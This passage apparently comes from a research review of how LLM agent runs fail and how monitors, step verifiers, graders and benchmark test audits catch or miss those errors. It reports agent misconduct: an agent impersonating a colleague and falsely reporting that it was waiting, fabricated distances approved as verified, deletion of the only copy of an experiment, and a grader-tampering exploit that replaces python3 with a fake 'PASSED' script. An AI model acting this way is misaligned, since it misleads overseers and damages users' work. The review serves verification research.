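In a November 2026 study, Wang and colleagues tried to trace the whole course of a failure. For each run, they filled in an "episode record" covering where the error began, how it spread, whether anyone detected it, how the system responded, and what the outcome was. The record also includes any evidence against the error that was already in the log, and which kinds of check could have caught it.

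They illustrate the record with an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. Instead of finding Alex in the company chat, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. The failure began when the agent decided to rename the account. Letting it wait for 81 turns was a separate error, a false continue, which a rule against stalled runs could have prevented.

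The main sample consists of 95 failed runs, 88 from Who&When and seven from the human-labeled part of the MAST collection. It is not random, and it omits seven very long logs. A separate instance of Claude, a language model, read each run in full and filled in 38 fields. Wang and colleagues report no figures for agreement with human annotators, but they required every step in a record to point to a specific place in the log, so readers can check it. Claude rated its confidence as high for 38 records, medium for 55 and low for two.

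According to these records, the median error began 18% of the way through the run. The error was a wrong decision made with adequate information in 42% of runs and a fabrication, such as a false claim to have looked something up, in 26%. The annotator placed the start of the error at the same step as the Who&When label in 40 of 88 runs, and at a later step in 11. In most of those 11, the labeled step was a real mistake that the agents had repaired, and a different mistake caused the failure.

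In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), an agent had the evidence in its input and did nothing about it. Usually no agent mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. In 29 runs an agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem. The system then usually replanned or tried again, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the new plan changed the next action but still relied on the same false belief.

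These figures need a comparison with successful runs, which the study lacks. An agent that noticed the evidence and corrected itself would probably have succeeded, so its run would not be in the sample. Zhao and colleagues found that agents had recovered from errors in most successful runs. The 88% therefore describes only failed runs, not how often agents ignore evidence in general. Because the sample contains only failed runs, it is also unsurprising that no response in it fully worked.

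The study is most useful for what it adds to the MAST label "incorrect verification". Claude gave this label to 44 runs, in which the errors had begun in five different ways:

| How the error began | Runs | What a check would have needed to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision | 16 | The reasons for the decision, using information the agent had not relied on |
| Fabrication | 16 | The source of the claimed fact |
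| Garbled handoff between agents | 6 | The user's original request |
| Misread result | 4 | The result itself |
| Defective instructions | 2 | Whether the instructions made sense |

A verifier that carefully checks an answer against a garbled request will approve a correct answer to the wrong question. A stricter verifier would not help unless it also had the original request. The label shows only that checking failed, so to fix the system, a developer also needs to know how the error began.

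Wang and colleagues also estimated that an independent judge that read the neglected evidence would have addressed the error in 74% of the runs. Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. These estimates come from reading logs and were not tested with reruns, and the results of Shen and colleagues give reason to be cautious about such judgments.

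### Failures caused by the harness

During annotation, Wang and colleagues noticed that many runs of Magentic-One, one of the systems in Who&When, ended the same way. Magentic-One has an orchestrator, an agent that directs the others and regularly asks a model to assess their progress. In each of these runs, the model provider's content filter rejected one of those requests, the run crashed, and the harness then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced.

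A text search of all the original logs, independent of Claude's annotations, found this crash in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs (45%) and in none of the 126 runs of the other systems. Of those 26 runs, 25 ended with such an answer. The Who&When labels have no category for harness faults, and they attribute the failure to the orchestrator in four of those 25 runs and to another agent, usually the web-browsing agent, in the other 21.

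Those labels may still be right about the agents. A web-browsing agent may have made a serious mistake long before the filter ended the run, and in eight of the 95 annotated runs Claude recorded a harness fault as a second, independent cause. But correcting the agent's mistake would not have led to success if the crash had still occurred. The crash may not have been a false abort either, since the agents might have failed anyway. Finding out would require resuming the runs with the filter problem fixed.

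Recording how a run ended separately from whether it solved the task helps tell a checker's error apart from an ordinary task failure. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for 52,168 runs. It counts a run as a valid completion if the run ends normally and gives the grader something to grade, whether or not the answer is right. A valid completion with a wrong answer may be an ordinary task failure. A run that crashes can still earn credit if the agent had already done the work. For some models, the harness with the best task scores was not the one with the most valid completions.

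When a run ends abnormally, the fault may lie with the agent or with the test harness. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), which tests customer-support agents, checks for possible causes in a fixed order. It first looks for infrastructure faults, such as a timeout of the test environment, an error in the verifier or a long provider outage, and it regrades and excludes the affected runs. It then considers whether the agent lacked a rule, failed to ask the customer for a necessary detail, or crashed. A timeout of the test environment therefore counts as a harness fault, while a timeout by the agent partway through a case counts as an agent failure.

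Judging a stopping rule requires separating timeouts by cause. A timeout is likely to be a false abort if the agent was waiting for its last test to finish, but not if it was repeating a useless command. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) leaves all timeouts out of its breakdown of failures, on the grounds that they reflect constraints of the environment, an approach too simple for this purpose.

### A decision procedure

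The tests can be run in the following order if the harness has saved the log and, for stopped runs, the state of the environment.

1. Find out what ended the run and what produced the final answer. If the harness or a provider failed, record a harness fault and rerun the task before judging the agent.
2. Check that the grader's verdict is right.
3. If a monitor or limit stopped the run, resume the same agent from the saved state several times, without help and with enough budget to finish. The share of successes is the chance that the stop threw away. Compare it with the agent's success rate on fresh attempts, which shows whether the task was simply too hard for it.
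4. If a check approved a step or result, inspect what it approved as it stood at that moment. If it was already wrong, record a false acceptance.
5. Mark where the agent's error began, whether or not a check also failed. If no harness fault or checker's error turns up, the run is an ordinary task failure.

When the content filter ended a Magentic-One run, the first step identifies a harness fault, because no agent produced the answer. If the web-browsing agent had already opened the wrong page, that is recorded as a possible second cause. Whether the agents would have solved the task remains unknown until someone reruns it.

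The Matplotlib run was an ordinary task failure. Nothing interfered with the agent, which looked in the wrong part of the code at step 6 and never recovered. If a monitor had stopped the run after step 5, the third step of the procedure would have given 9 successes in 32 continuations, so the monitor would have ended a run that still had a real chance of success. A stop after step 6 would have been correct.

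In another run from the November study, both an agent and a checker made errors. The agents had to report gyms, and the first error came when one of them made up "simulated" distances instead of looking up the real ones. A verifying agent noted this and still reported the gyms as verified. That was a false acceptance, because the distances had no basis when the verifier approved them.

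## How do intermediate errors get past a checker?

The verifier in the gym run had detected that the distances were only simulated, so more evidence would not have helped. Other checkers miss errors because their tests are too weak to expose them or because they never receive the evidence that would reveal them.

### Weak checks and missing evidence

A check is too shallow if a wrong result can easily pass it. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that wrote a script to wait for a database to start. The script misread the database's address, treating the host and port as the database's name. It would have passed a syntax check, but the agent ran it on a full address and saw it fail.

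Luo and colleagues measured how often such checks work for ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1. They found the point in each run where the agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt that state by replaying the commands, and ran the official tests on it. The agents checked their solutions in 99.5% of cases but detected only 61% of the wrong ones. When an agent checked its solution and found no fault, the solution was correct 52% of the time. That figure is low partly because most first solutions were wrong.

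Some actions do damage without producing an error message, so a checker that looks only for error messages will miss them. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested code edits that use line numbers to locate the change. When the file had shifted by one line, these edits silently corrupted 99.1% of files. Edits that quote the text they replace fail visibly instead, so a simple checker can catch the failure.

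Even a thorough check can miss an intermediate error if it examines only the final outcome. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The run still passed its outcome check and counted as solved. Reading only the end of a run can also miss errors. In about 84% of the failed coding and terminal runs in this study, the last step was correct.

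Omissions are particularly hard to catch because they give a checker no statement to contradict. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested LLMs as checkers of written chains of reasoning. They caught 31% of missing premises when given a generic instruction and 79% when given a list of error types to look for. The false alarm rate was 20% in both cases.

### Shared premises and wrong tasks

A checker can have all the evidence and still repeat the worker's mistake. The proof-writing system in *QED* (2026) at first used the same model, in separate calls, to write and check proofs. The verifier could not see the prover's working, but it still often missed subtle flaws because it tended to reason in the same way. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in agent runs, where some verifiers started from the same inputs and reached the same wrong decision.

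More capable workers can be harder to check. According to *Variation in Verification* (2025), strong models reason consistently from an early mistake and produce a well-structured but wrong solution. Weak models more often contradict themselves, and verifiers reject their work more easily.

A checker may also check the wrong task. CaptainAgent, one of the systems that Wang and colleagues studied, has a manager that assembles a team of expert agents for each question. In 10 of its 59 annotated runs, the manager gave the team a garbled or substituted question, so the agents who answered never received the original.

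*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that GPT-5.4, when judging coding tasks, frequently treated optional conditions as required, which leads to false rejections. Model judges in the same study also accepted partial evidence as full proof, which leads to false acceptances.

### Problems noticed but not fixed

A detected error still gets through if no agent acts on it. In 14 of the runs that Wang and colleagues annotated, an agent expressed doubt, for example by writing "please verify", but no agent followed up. Even when their own checks had exposed a wrong solution, the agents in the study by Luo and colleagues fixed it only 49% of the time.

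A retry can also repeat the mistaken assumption that caused the error. An agent that wrongly assumes a file is in one folder might respond to an alarm by searching that folder again with a different command. When Magentic-One's orchestrator detected a loop and ordered a new plan, the plan often kept the mistaken assumption, so the agents began looping again in a different way.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tested retries by injecting five kinds of fault into 25 runs. All 21 behavioral alarms led to a repair attempt, but retrying fixed only goal drift, in four of five runs. Presumably a reminder of the goal is enough to correct drift, but corrupted information remains in the agent's input when it retries.

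### A ten-step example

If an agent has a 3% chance of making an error at each of ten steps, about 26% of runs (1 − 0.97¹⁰) will contain at least one error. The 3% is realistic for software work, where Rahman and colleagues found that 3.0% of steps were wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. This clustering adds errors to runs that already have one, but it does not change the share of runs with at least one error.

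If a checker independently catches 80% of errors and the agent repairs every error caught, the chance of an uncaught error at each step falls to 0.6% (3% × 20%), and the share of runs left with an error falls to 1 − 0.994¹⁰, or about 6%.

"Independently" means that the checker's blind spots have nothing to do with where the agent errs. If both struggle with the same steps, the checker catches fewer errors, even though it is still blind on only 20% of steps overall. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models' errors coincide. Applied here, let *p* be the chance that the agent errs at a step, *q* the chance that the checker would miss an error there, and *ρ* the correlation between the two. The chance of an uncaught error is then

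*pq + ρ × √(p(1 − p)) × √(q(1 − q))*

With *p* at 3% and *q* at 20%, this comes to 0.6% plus 6.8% times *ρ*:

| Correlation (*ρ*) | Share of the agent's errors missed | Runs left with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 65% | 18% |
| 0.35 | Nearly all | 26% |

With these error rates, the correlation can be at most about 0.35. At that level, nearly every error occurs on a step where the checker cannot detect it, so the checker catches almost none.

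Gorbett and colleagues measured real correlations by having pairs of models judge the same true and false claims. With one method of reading the models' internal activations, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. These values are not in the table because the error rates and tasks were different. Mixing families made little difference to the result that matters, the share of false claims that both models accepted. It fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with that method and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Each model's accuracy matters too, so an accurate checker from the agent's own family may be better than a less accurate one from another family.

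Judges' errors may overlap less in agent tasks. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* found that the errors of three leading judges overlapped by 16–21% on average.

The assumption that every caught error gets repaired is also optimistic. Detecting 61% of errors and repairing 49% of those, as in the terminal study, removes only about 30% of all errors. Those figures describe whole solutions, but a step checker with the same rates would leave an error in 19% of the ten-step runs.

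### Step-level verifiers

A step-level verifier judges individual steps as well as, or instead of, the final result. A general-purpose model can do this if given instructions and the record of the run. Rahman and colleagues numbered the steps, each consisting of the agent's thought, its action and the environment's response. They then asked the model for the number of the earliest mistaken step, or −1 if there was none.

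A process reward model is trained to score steps. As defined in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), it gives the probability that the latest step is correct, given the problem and the steps so far. Because it needs no later steps, it can score steps during a run. Other researchers use the name for models that predict whether the run will eventually succeed. Shen and colleagues measured this likelihood of success, the "prefix value", which can be high just after a mistake if the agent usually recovers.

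Training a checker requires labeled steps, which are expensive to get from people. For *TRAIL* (2025), Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues paid annotators $12.66 per run, and each run took 30–40 minutes to label. Many datasets mark only the first error, because it is often unclear what a correct step would be after that. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) adds a neutral label for exploratory steps that contribute nothing, so harmless dead ends don't count as mistakes.

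A cheaper method takes labels from the final outcome. In its simplest form, it marks every step of a successful run correct and every step of a failed run wrong. Rahman and colleagues report that annotators found a mistake in 44% of solved software runs and 23% of solved terminal runs, and this labeling would teach a verifier that those mistakes were correct. Failed software runs in their benchmark averaged 28 steps, and this labeling would mark all of them wrong, including the roughly 18 that came before the first mistake.

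*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes a more precise method, Monte Carlo estimation. Like the measurement by Shen and colleagues, it scores a step by the share of sampled continuations that succeed. But a mistake that the agent usually repairs gets a high score, and a sound step on a task the agent rarely solves gets a low one. With agents, the method also requires restoring the environment for every continuation, which is impossible after an action such as sending a real email.

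### Errors that agents repair

An agent on an airline's website typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the mistake one step later and soon reopened the site to continue. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,403 such errors from 1,259 runs of agents that operate computers and websites. Two models proposed the labels, and three researchers checked them.

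The agents recovered from 725 of the errors without help. They recovered from 55% of errors on desktop tasks, in a median of two steps, and 33% on web tasks, in a median of three. The longest recovery took 78 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 66% of its errors, compared with 46% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Runs in which the agent recovered from every error succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 18% when it recovered from only some errors and 21% when it recovered from none. This suggests that a checker should give more weight to whether any error remains than to how many the agent has made. It does not prove that recovery caused the success, because easier tasks may make both more likely.

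Duan and colleagues also trained a predictor to judge, as an error occurs, whether the agent will recover. About 70% of its warnings that an error would persist were right, and it caught 59–75% of the persistent errors, depending on the agent's model. If every warning led to an interruption, almost three in ten interruptions would stop an agent that was going to recover. The study did not test any interventions.

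Feedback from the environment seems to matter more for recovery than whether the agent notices its mistake. Rahman and colleagues found that agents solved the task after a first mistake in 72% of software runs but only 19% of terminal runs. Within each group, agents that noticed the mistake did barely better than those that did not. Software runs probably had the higher rate because failing tests expose errors and passing tests confirm the repair. The team presents these recovery findings as directional because the samples are smaller.

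### Finding the error in a long run

The TRAIL benchmark contains 148 annotated runs, with 841 errors, in which agents answer research questions or repair software. Deshpande and colleagues asked eight models to list every error with its location and category. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 54.6% for location on the research runs and 23.8% on the software runs. When the category also had to be right, its scores fell to 18.3% and 5.0%. Three models could not process the software runs because the logs exceeded their input limits.

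*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) defines these scores as shares of the errors a model reported, so a model that reports one obvious error and misses five others can score well.

Rahman and colleagues studied a narrower task, finding the first mistake in a run. They collected 2,518 runs and counted a step as a mistake if it was a decision that changed something, was wrong on the evidence available at the time, and led away from any path that could still solve the task. Of the runs with a marked mistake, 343 still succeeded, although the last condition, read literally, would rule out recovery. Two annotators worked independently, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed well on the location (kappa 0.73), though the exact step remained open to some doubt. The team then chose 1,423 of the runs for a benchmark called TRAVERSE and tested six model judges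 on it.

Two other recent studies used Who&When and its "decisive step" labels. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared many methods on 126 Who&When runs, leaving out the 58 from Magentic-One. *DeFA* (2026) uses the dependencies between steps to trace a failure back to its source. It also covers Who&When Pro, a newer collection with deliberately injected errors.

| Study | Runs | Exact step found by the best method |
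|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 306 software runs, 28 steps on average | 26.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 541 terminal runs, 35 steps on average | 32.3% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 38 bioinformatics runs, 12 steps on average | 63.2% |
| Zhao and colleagues, *CatchBench* | 126 Who&When runs | 45% (random choice: 12%) |
| *DeFA* | Who&When, all lengths tested | 52.7% |
| *DeFA* | Who&When, runs of 33–130 steps | 17.2% |
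| *DeFA* | Who&When Pro | 80.3% |

Scores are much lower on long runs, but the rows also differ in other ways. The annotators of the bioinformatics runs could see a model's suggestions while they worked, which may have brought their labels closer to the judges' answers. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that in one of the systems in Who&When Pro, the recorded reasoning stops at the injected error, a clue that judges would not have in natural failures.

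A model with a low exact-match score can also be close to the right step. *AgentAtlas* (2026) notes that some models name the step where the error becomes visible, while the labeled step is the decision that caused it. When Rahman and colleagues accepted answers within three steps of the label, GPT-5.5's score on the software runs rose from 21.9% to 48.7%. That may be close enough for a developer reading the log, but not for a system that has to identify the exact action to undo.

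When judges had to decide whether a run contained any mistake, the best ones scored only about two points higher than a judge that flagged every run would have. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 69.9% on software runs and 88.2% on terminal runs. Flagging every run would have scored about 68% and 86%, because so many of the runs contained mistakes. On software runs, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the runs with a mistake, but its precision implies that it also flagged about 55% of the clean ones. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only about 17% of the clean runs, but it caught just 32% of the flawed ones. Neither judge would be safe to use alone as a monitor, though newer models may do better.

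Rahman and colleagues also trained a small verifier, Scout, with 4 billion parameters. Gemini 3 Flash, given the correct labels, wrote a step-by-step analysis of each training run, and the team kept only the analyses that matched the labels. Scout first learned to imitate these analyses, then wrote its own and was rewarded for accurate ones.

The reward had to prevent Scout from calling every step correct. In a run with 18 correct steps and 2 wrong ones, that strategy gets 100% of the correct steps right and none of the wrong ones. Averaging the two accuracies still gives 0.5, but multiplying them gives zero, so the team used the product. This product made up 70% of the reward for a flawed run, and the other 30% depended on the verdict on the whole run.

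The team reports that Scout locates first mistakes more accurately than the much larger judges. The team also used Scout to choose among several attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the attempts Scout chose succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 84.3% for those Gemini 3.1 Pro chose and 81.8% for single attempts by Claude Opus 4.6. On SWE-bench Verified, the gain over single attempts by the same Claude model was smaller, from 75.6% to 78.0%. Choosing the best of several finished runs requires only a good ranking, so these gains do not show that Scout could find a mistake in time to correct it.

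## How reliable are the checks that approve a finished run?

Final checks make many errors, even though they can use the whole run and everything it produced, which checks during the run cannot. Older model judges of web tasks accept 22–60% of failed runs. A much stricter verifier from 2026 accepts 1–8% of failed runs but rejects about a third of successful ones. In coding benchmarks, auditors have found tests that accept incorrect patches or reject correct ones, often both in the same benchmark.

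### Tests, end states and model judges

Tests run the finished program on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. They cannot reveal a fault in behavior that no test exercises. The expected results often come from a single reference solution, so tests can reject other valid solutions. If the system that wrote the patch also writes the tests, both can reflect the same misreading of the issue. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of patch evaluations, cites an experiment in which 22% of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet patches that passed generated tests failed the benchmark's hidden tests, compared with 33% for GPT-4o.

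An end-state comparison checks what the run changed, such as files or database records, but not how the agent made those changes. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a refund that company policy allows only after the customer confirms it. The database shows the refund, but only the conversation shows whether the agent asked first. Because an agent's words do not prove that it acted, the paper's system relies on the database wherever possible and uses the conversation only for the rest.

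A model judge reads the record of the run, so it cannot check anything the record omits, such as whether an edited document was saved. Its verdicts can also vary. Zhang and colleagues report that the judge in MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, changed its verdict on identical input for 72 of 500 tasks.

Veritas has a language model write the final check for each task before any agent attempts it. These checks agreed fairly well with the official verdicts on customer-service tasks (kappa 0.79) but much less on terminal tasks (0.47). When the checks were wrong, they mostly rejected correct work.

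### The Universal Verifier

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, a model judge for agents that operate websites. It scores a run against a rubric, a list of criteria worth points. Its design follows four principles: criteria are specific and do not overlap, process and outcome are scored separately, the process score is not lowered for obstacles outside the agent's control, and the judge searches every screenshot for evidence.

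The team found that poor rubrics caused many false rejections. One task was to find a concert in Nashville on Eventbrite and then look up songs by the performers on Spotify. An early rubric also required ticket prices and links, which the user had not requested, so the run scored 5 out of 9 and failed. With a rubric limited to the user's request, the same run scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

When rubric criteria overlap, an agent loses points several times for one mistake. In one task, an agent had to find which member of either of two boy bands had the longest last name and report his net worth. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, and the verifier deducted points for that choice but not again for reporting Timberlake's net worth. The verifier also writes the rubric before it sees the run, because a model that writes the rubric while looking at the run tends to write criteria the agent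 has already met.

The process score is the number of points earned divided by the number available, leaving out criteria that turned out not to apply. When the score is compared with human labels, 0.8 or more counts as a success. The outcome is a yes-or-no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but is then blocked by a login wall gets full process credit but fails on outcome.

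The process score depends on which failures the agent could have avoided. The agent loses no points for CAPTCHAs, sold-out items or closed businesses, but it does for choosing the wrong product, inventing a fact or giving up after one attempt. A developer training an agent might use the process score to avoid punishing it for a website's faults, but a user can judge whether to rely on the result only from the outcome.

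The verifier finds evidence by rating every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and then examining the most relevant ones. A run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 model calls. In one run, this search showed that the agent had reported a 6.2% improvement from a research paper, although the abstract on its screen gave 2.8%.

### How well it agrees with people

Rosset and colleagues built CUAVerifierBench to measure verifiers. It contains 246 runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent, with human labels for both process and outcome. In-house experts labeled 140 runs, and at least two outside annotators labeled each of the other 106. The table gives error rates for outcome. The false acceptance rate is the share of human-labeled failures that the verifier accepted, and the false rejection rate is the share of human-labeled successes that it rejected.

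| Verifier and model | False acceptance, in-house set | False rejection, in-house set | False acceptance, outside set | False rejection, outside set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

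Giving the two older judges a newer model made them accept fewer failed runs but reject more successful ones. The Universal Verifier did better on the in-house set, where it accepted almost no failed runs and rejected about as many successful ones as the original WebJudge did.

Both sets of labels have a weakness. The Universal Verifier's designer tuned it on the in-house set, so the 1% figure may be too low. The outside annotators settled their labels after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasons. Measured against their earlier, blind labels, the verifier falsely rejected 62% of successful runs and falsely accepted 5% of failed ones.

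When the annotators saw the verdicts, they changed 34 of their outcome judgments, 31 of them from success to failure. Some of these changes corrected real oversights. For example, one annotator had approved a search for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions, then noticed a cheaper listing on the screen. In other cases, the annotators may have simply deferred to a detailed explanation, and the study's design makes it impossible to tell these cases from real corrections.

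The team's main claim is that the verifier agrees with people as often as they agree with each other. On the outside set, this holds only for labels that the verifier had already influenced. The verifier's kappa with the outside labels was 0.58, compared with 0.53–0.57 between annotators. Its kappa with the blind labels was 0.39, while two annotators working blind reached 0.57.

### VeriCUA: inspecting the machine afterwards

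*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier that can inspect the machine as well as the recording, with read-only access. After the agent finishes, the verifier explores the machine to find where the application stores its data, then writes a list of requirements. It checks each requirement with screenshots or with code that reads files, settings and databases, and uses the results to choose the next check.

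VeriCUA applies fixed rules to these findings to reach a verdict. It can count a requirement as met based on a single reading of stored data, but not on the agent's own claim that it finished. It needs two separate checks to rule a requirement unmet, and it abstains if the evidence is inconclusive.

Sun and colleagues tested it on phone tasks (AndroidWorld), desktop tasks (OSWorld) and scientific software (ScienceBoard), using each benchmark's own grader as the reference. They compared it with a model judge that saw only the final screenshot and with a script that a model wrote for each task. Abstentions count as rejections here.

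| Benchmark | Verifier | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Screenshot judge | 15.4% | 30.3% |
| AndroidWorld | Generated script | 16.9% | 15.2% |
| AndroidWorld | VeriCUA | 7.7% | 12.1% |
| OSWorld | Screenshot judge | 27.9% | 25.0% |
| OSWorld | Generated script | 25.9% | 21.9% |
| OSWorld | VeriCUA | 13.9% | 28.7% |
| ScienceBoard | Screenshot judge | 24.8% | 40.0% |
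| ScienceBoard | Generated script | 21.7% | 27.5% |
| ScienceBoard | VeriCUA | 5.4% | 40.0% |

VeriCUA cut false acceptance by roughly half or more, but on OSWorld and ScienceBoard it rejected more good runs than the generated script did. Many of those rejections may be abstentions, since VeriCUA gave no verdict on 22% of OSWorld runs and 30% of ScienceBoard runs. A developer could have a person review the runs without a verdict instead of discarding them.

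In two of the phone runs, VeriCUA found evidence in stored data that the other two verifiers missed. In the first, the agent had to record one video but recorded three and reported success. The other verifiers approved the run, but VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media store. In the second, the agent had to queue media in a given order. The other verifiers rejected the result, but VeriCUA found the correct queue in the player's database and approved it.

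VeriCUA's advantage is smaller when it has only a recording. On the hard part of a set of human-labeled recordings, VeriCUA using Gemini 3 Flash was right 70.4% of the time, compared with 69.7% for a single call to Claude Opus 4.8. On the full set, the single call did better, with 89.7% against VeriCUA's 87.2%. A stronger model reading the same recording can replace most of VeriCUA's extra searching, but it can't check database contents that the recording doesn't show.

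### Audits of coding tests

SWE-bench Verified was meant to be a reliable version of SWE-bench, with 500 tasks that engineers had screened for unfair tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. Of these, at least 59.4% had flaws that could make a correct solution fail. In one, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix fails unless the agent chooses that name. OpenAI audited tasks that its model found difficult, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, but it does mean that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, are flawed.

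Tests in the same benchmark also pass wrong patches. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reran patches from the 30 best agents against new, stronger tests. These tests rejected 19.8% of the patches that had passed, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

Some of those rejections may be mistaken. Wu and colleagues note that SWE-ABS found 53 tasks in which its new tests depended on quirks of the reference patch, and revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation. PatchDiff, another study they review, took 877 passing patches and ran all the projects' developer-written tests instead of the benchmark's selection. Only 68 patches (7.8%) failed. PatchDiff also compared the patches' behavior with that of the reference solutions and found differences in 260. The researchers examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 wrong, 4 right and 51 uncertain. These tasks may therefore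 have no single false-acceptance rate, because the issue descriptions often don't specify the correct behavior.

Strengthening tests safely also requires several correct solutions to check the new tests against. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks, and identified 484 wrong patches that passed the existing tests. New tests caught 264 of them. On many of the other tasks, the only correct patch available was the reference, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a new test would reject valid alternatives.

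OpenAI's February audit recommended moving to SWE-Bench Pro, a successor with longer tasks. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that advice. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks broken (27.4%), and engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). For 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests cover too little; the agents' figure was 4.1%.

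Datacurve, which makes the rival benchmark DeepSWE, had earlier audited SWE-Bench Pro's verdicts on patches. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve ran ten model configurations three times each on 30 random tasks and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted 8.5% of wrong patches and rejected 24% of right ones. If the 24% held for every model, even a perfect agent would score only 76%, yet OpenAI reports scores of up to 80.3%. So either the rate varies between models or the small sample overstates it.

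Datacurve found error rates of only 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE, but Zhang and colleagues report in *Veritas* that DeepSWE's tests pass incomplete patches on 36 of 106 tasks. Both findings can be correct, because Datacurve counted errors on patches that agents submitted, while Zhang and colleagues counted tasks on which an incomplete patch could pass. The second figure matters more if agents learn to exploit weak tests.

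The newest and most thorough audit is *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), in which SWE-Bench Pro's own developers repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the benchmark. After each change to an instruction, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution had to solve the task from the new text alone. Of the repairs, 223 changed only grading files, for example by limiting a run to the relevant tests, so the 66% is not an error rate. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks in the repaired version.

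| Audit | Sample | Tests may pass wrong work | Tests may fail right work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February | 138 often-failed SWE-bench Verified tasks | Not measured | 59.4% of tasks |
| Yu and colleagues | Passing patches on SWE-bench Verified | 19.8% of patches | Not measured |
| Datacurve | Patches for 30 SWE-Bench Pro tasks | 8.5% of wrong patches | 24% of right patches |
| OpenAI, July (engineers) | 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks | 9.4% of tasks | About 25% of tasks |
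| Dan and colleagues | The same 731 tasks | 4.7% of tasks | 55% of tasks, including 34% with faults in the grading setup |

Weak tests are probably more common than the last two rows suggest. OpenAI's first filter relied partly on failed attempts, and a weak test produces no failure to investigate. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an audit of 100 random tasks in which lenient tests were the most common fault. One task required letting users register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supplied an address.

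Good tests can still produce the wrong result if the agent can tamper with the environment they run in. SWE-Bench Pro originally graded each patch in the container the agent had just used. An agent could replace the container's `python3` program with a script that prints "PASSED" and get full credit without editing any source code. Dan and colleagues now copy the patch into a clean container before running the tests.

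### How a grader's errors spread

Because a grader's verdicts are the usual reference for judging a monitor, the grader's errors also distort the monitor's measured error rates.

In the earlier example of 200 runs, the monitor would stop 10 of the 100 good runs and 40 of the 100 bad ones. Suppose every run finishes, the grader rejects 20% of the good results and accepts 10% of the bad ones, and its errors are unrelated to the monitor's.

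The grader then passes 90 runs, 80 good and 10 bad, so the agent's success rate appears to be 45% instead of 50%. The monitor would have stopped 8 of those good runs and 4 of the bad ones, so its false abort rate appears to be 12/90, or 13%, instead of 10%.

The same grader can make a perfect monitor look flawed and a flawed one look perfect:

| Monitor | True false abort rate | Measured false abort rate | Failures truly caught | Failures apparently caught |
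|---|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor in the example | 10% | 13% | 40% | 35% |
| A perfect monitor | 0% | 11% | 100% | 82% |
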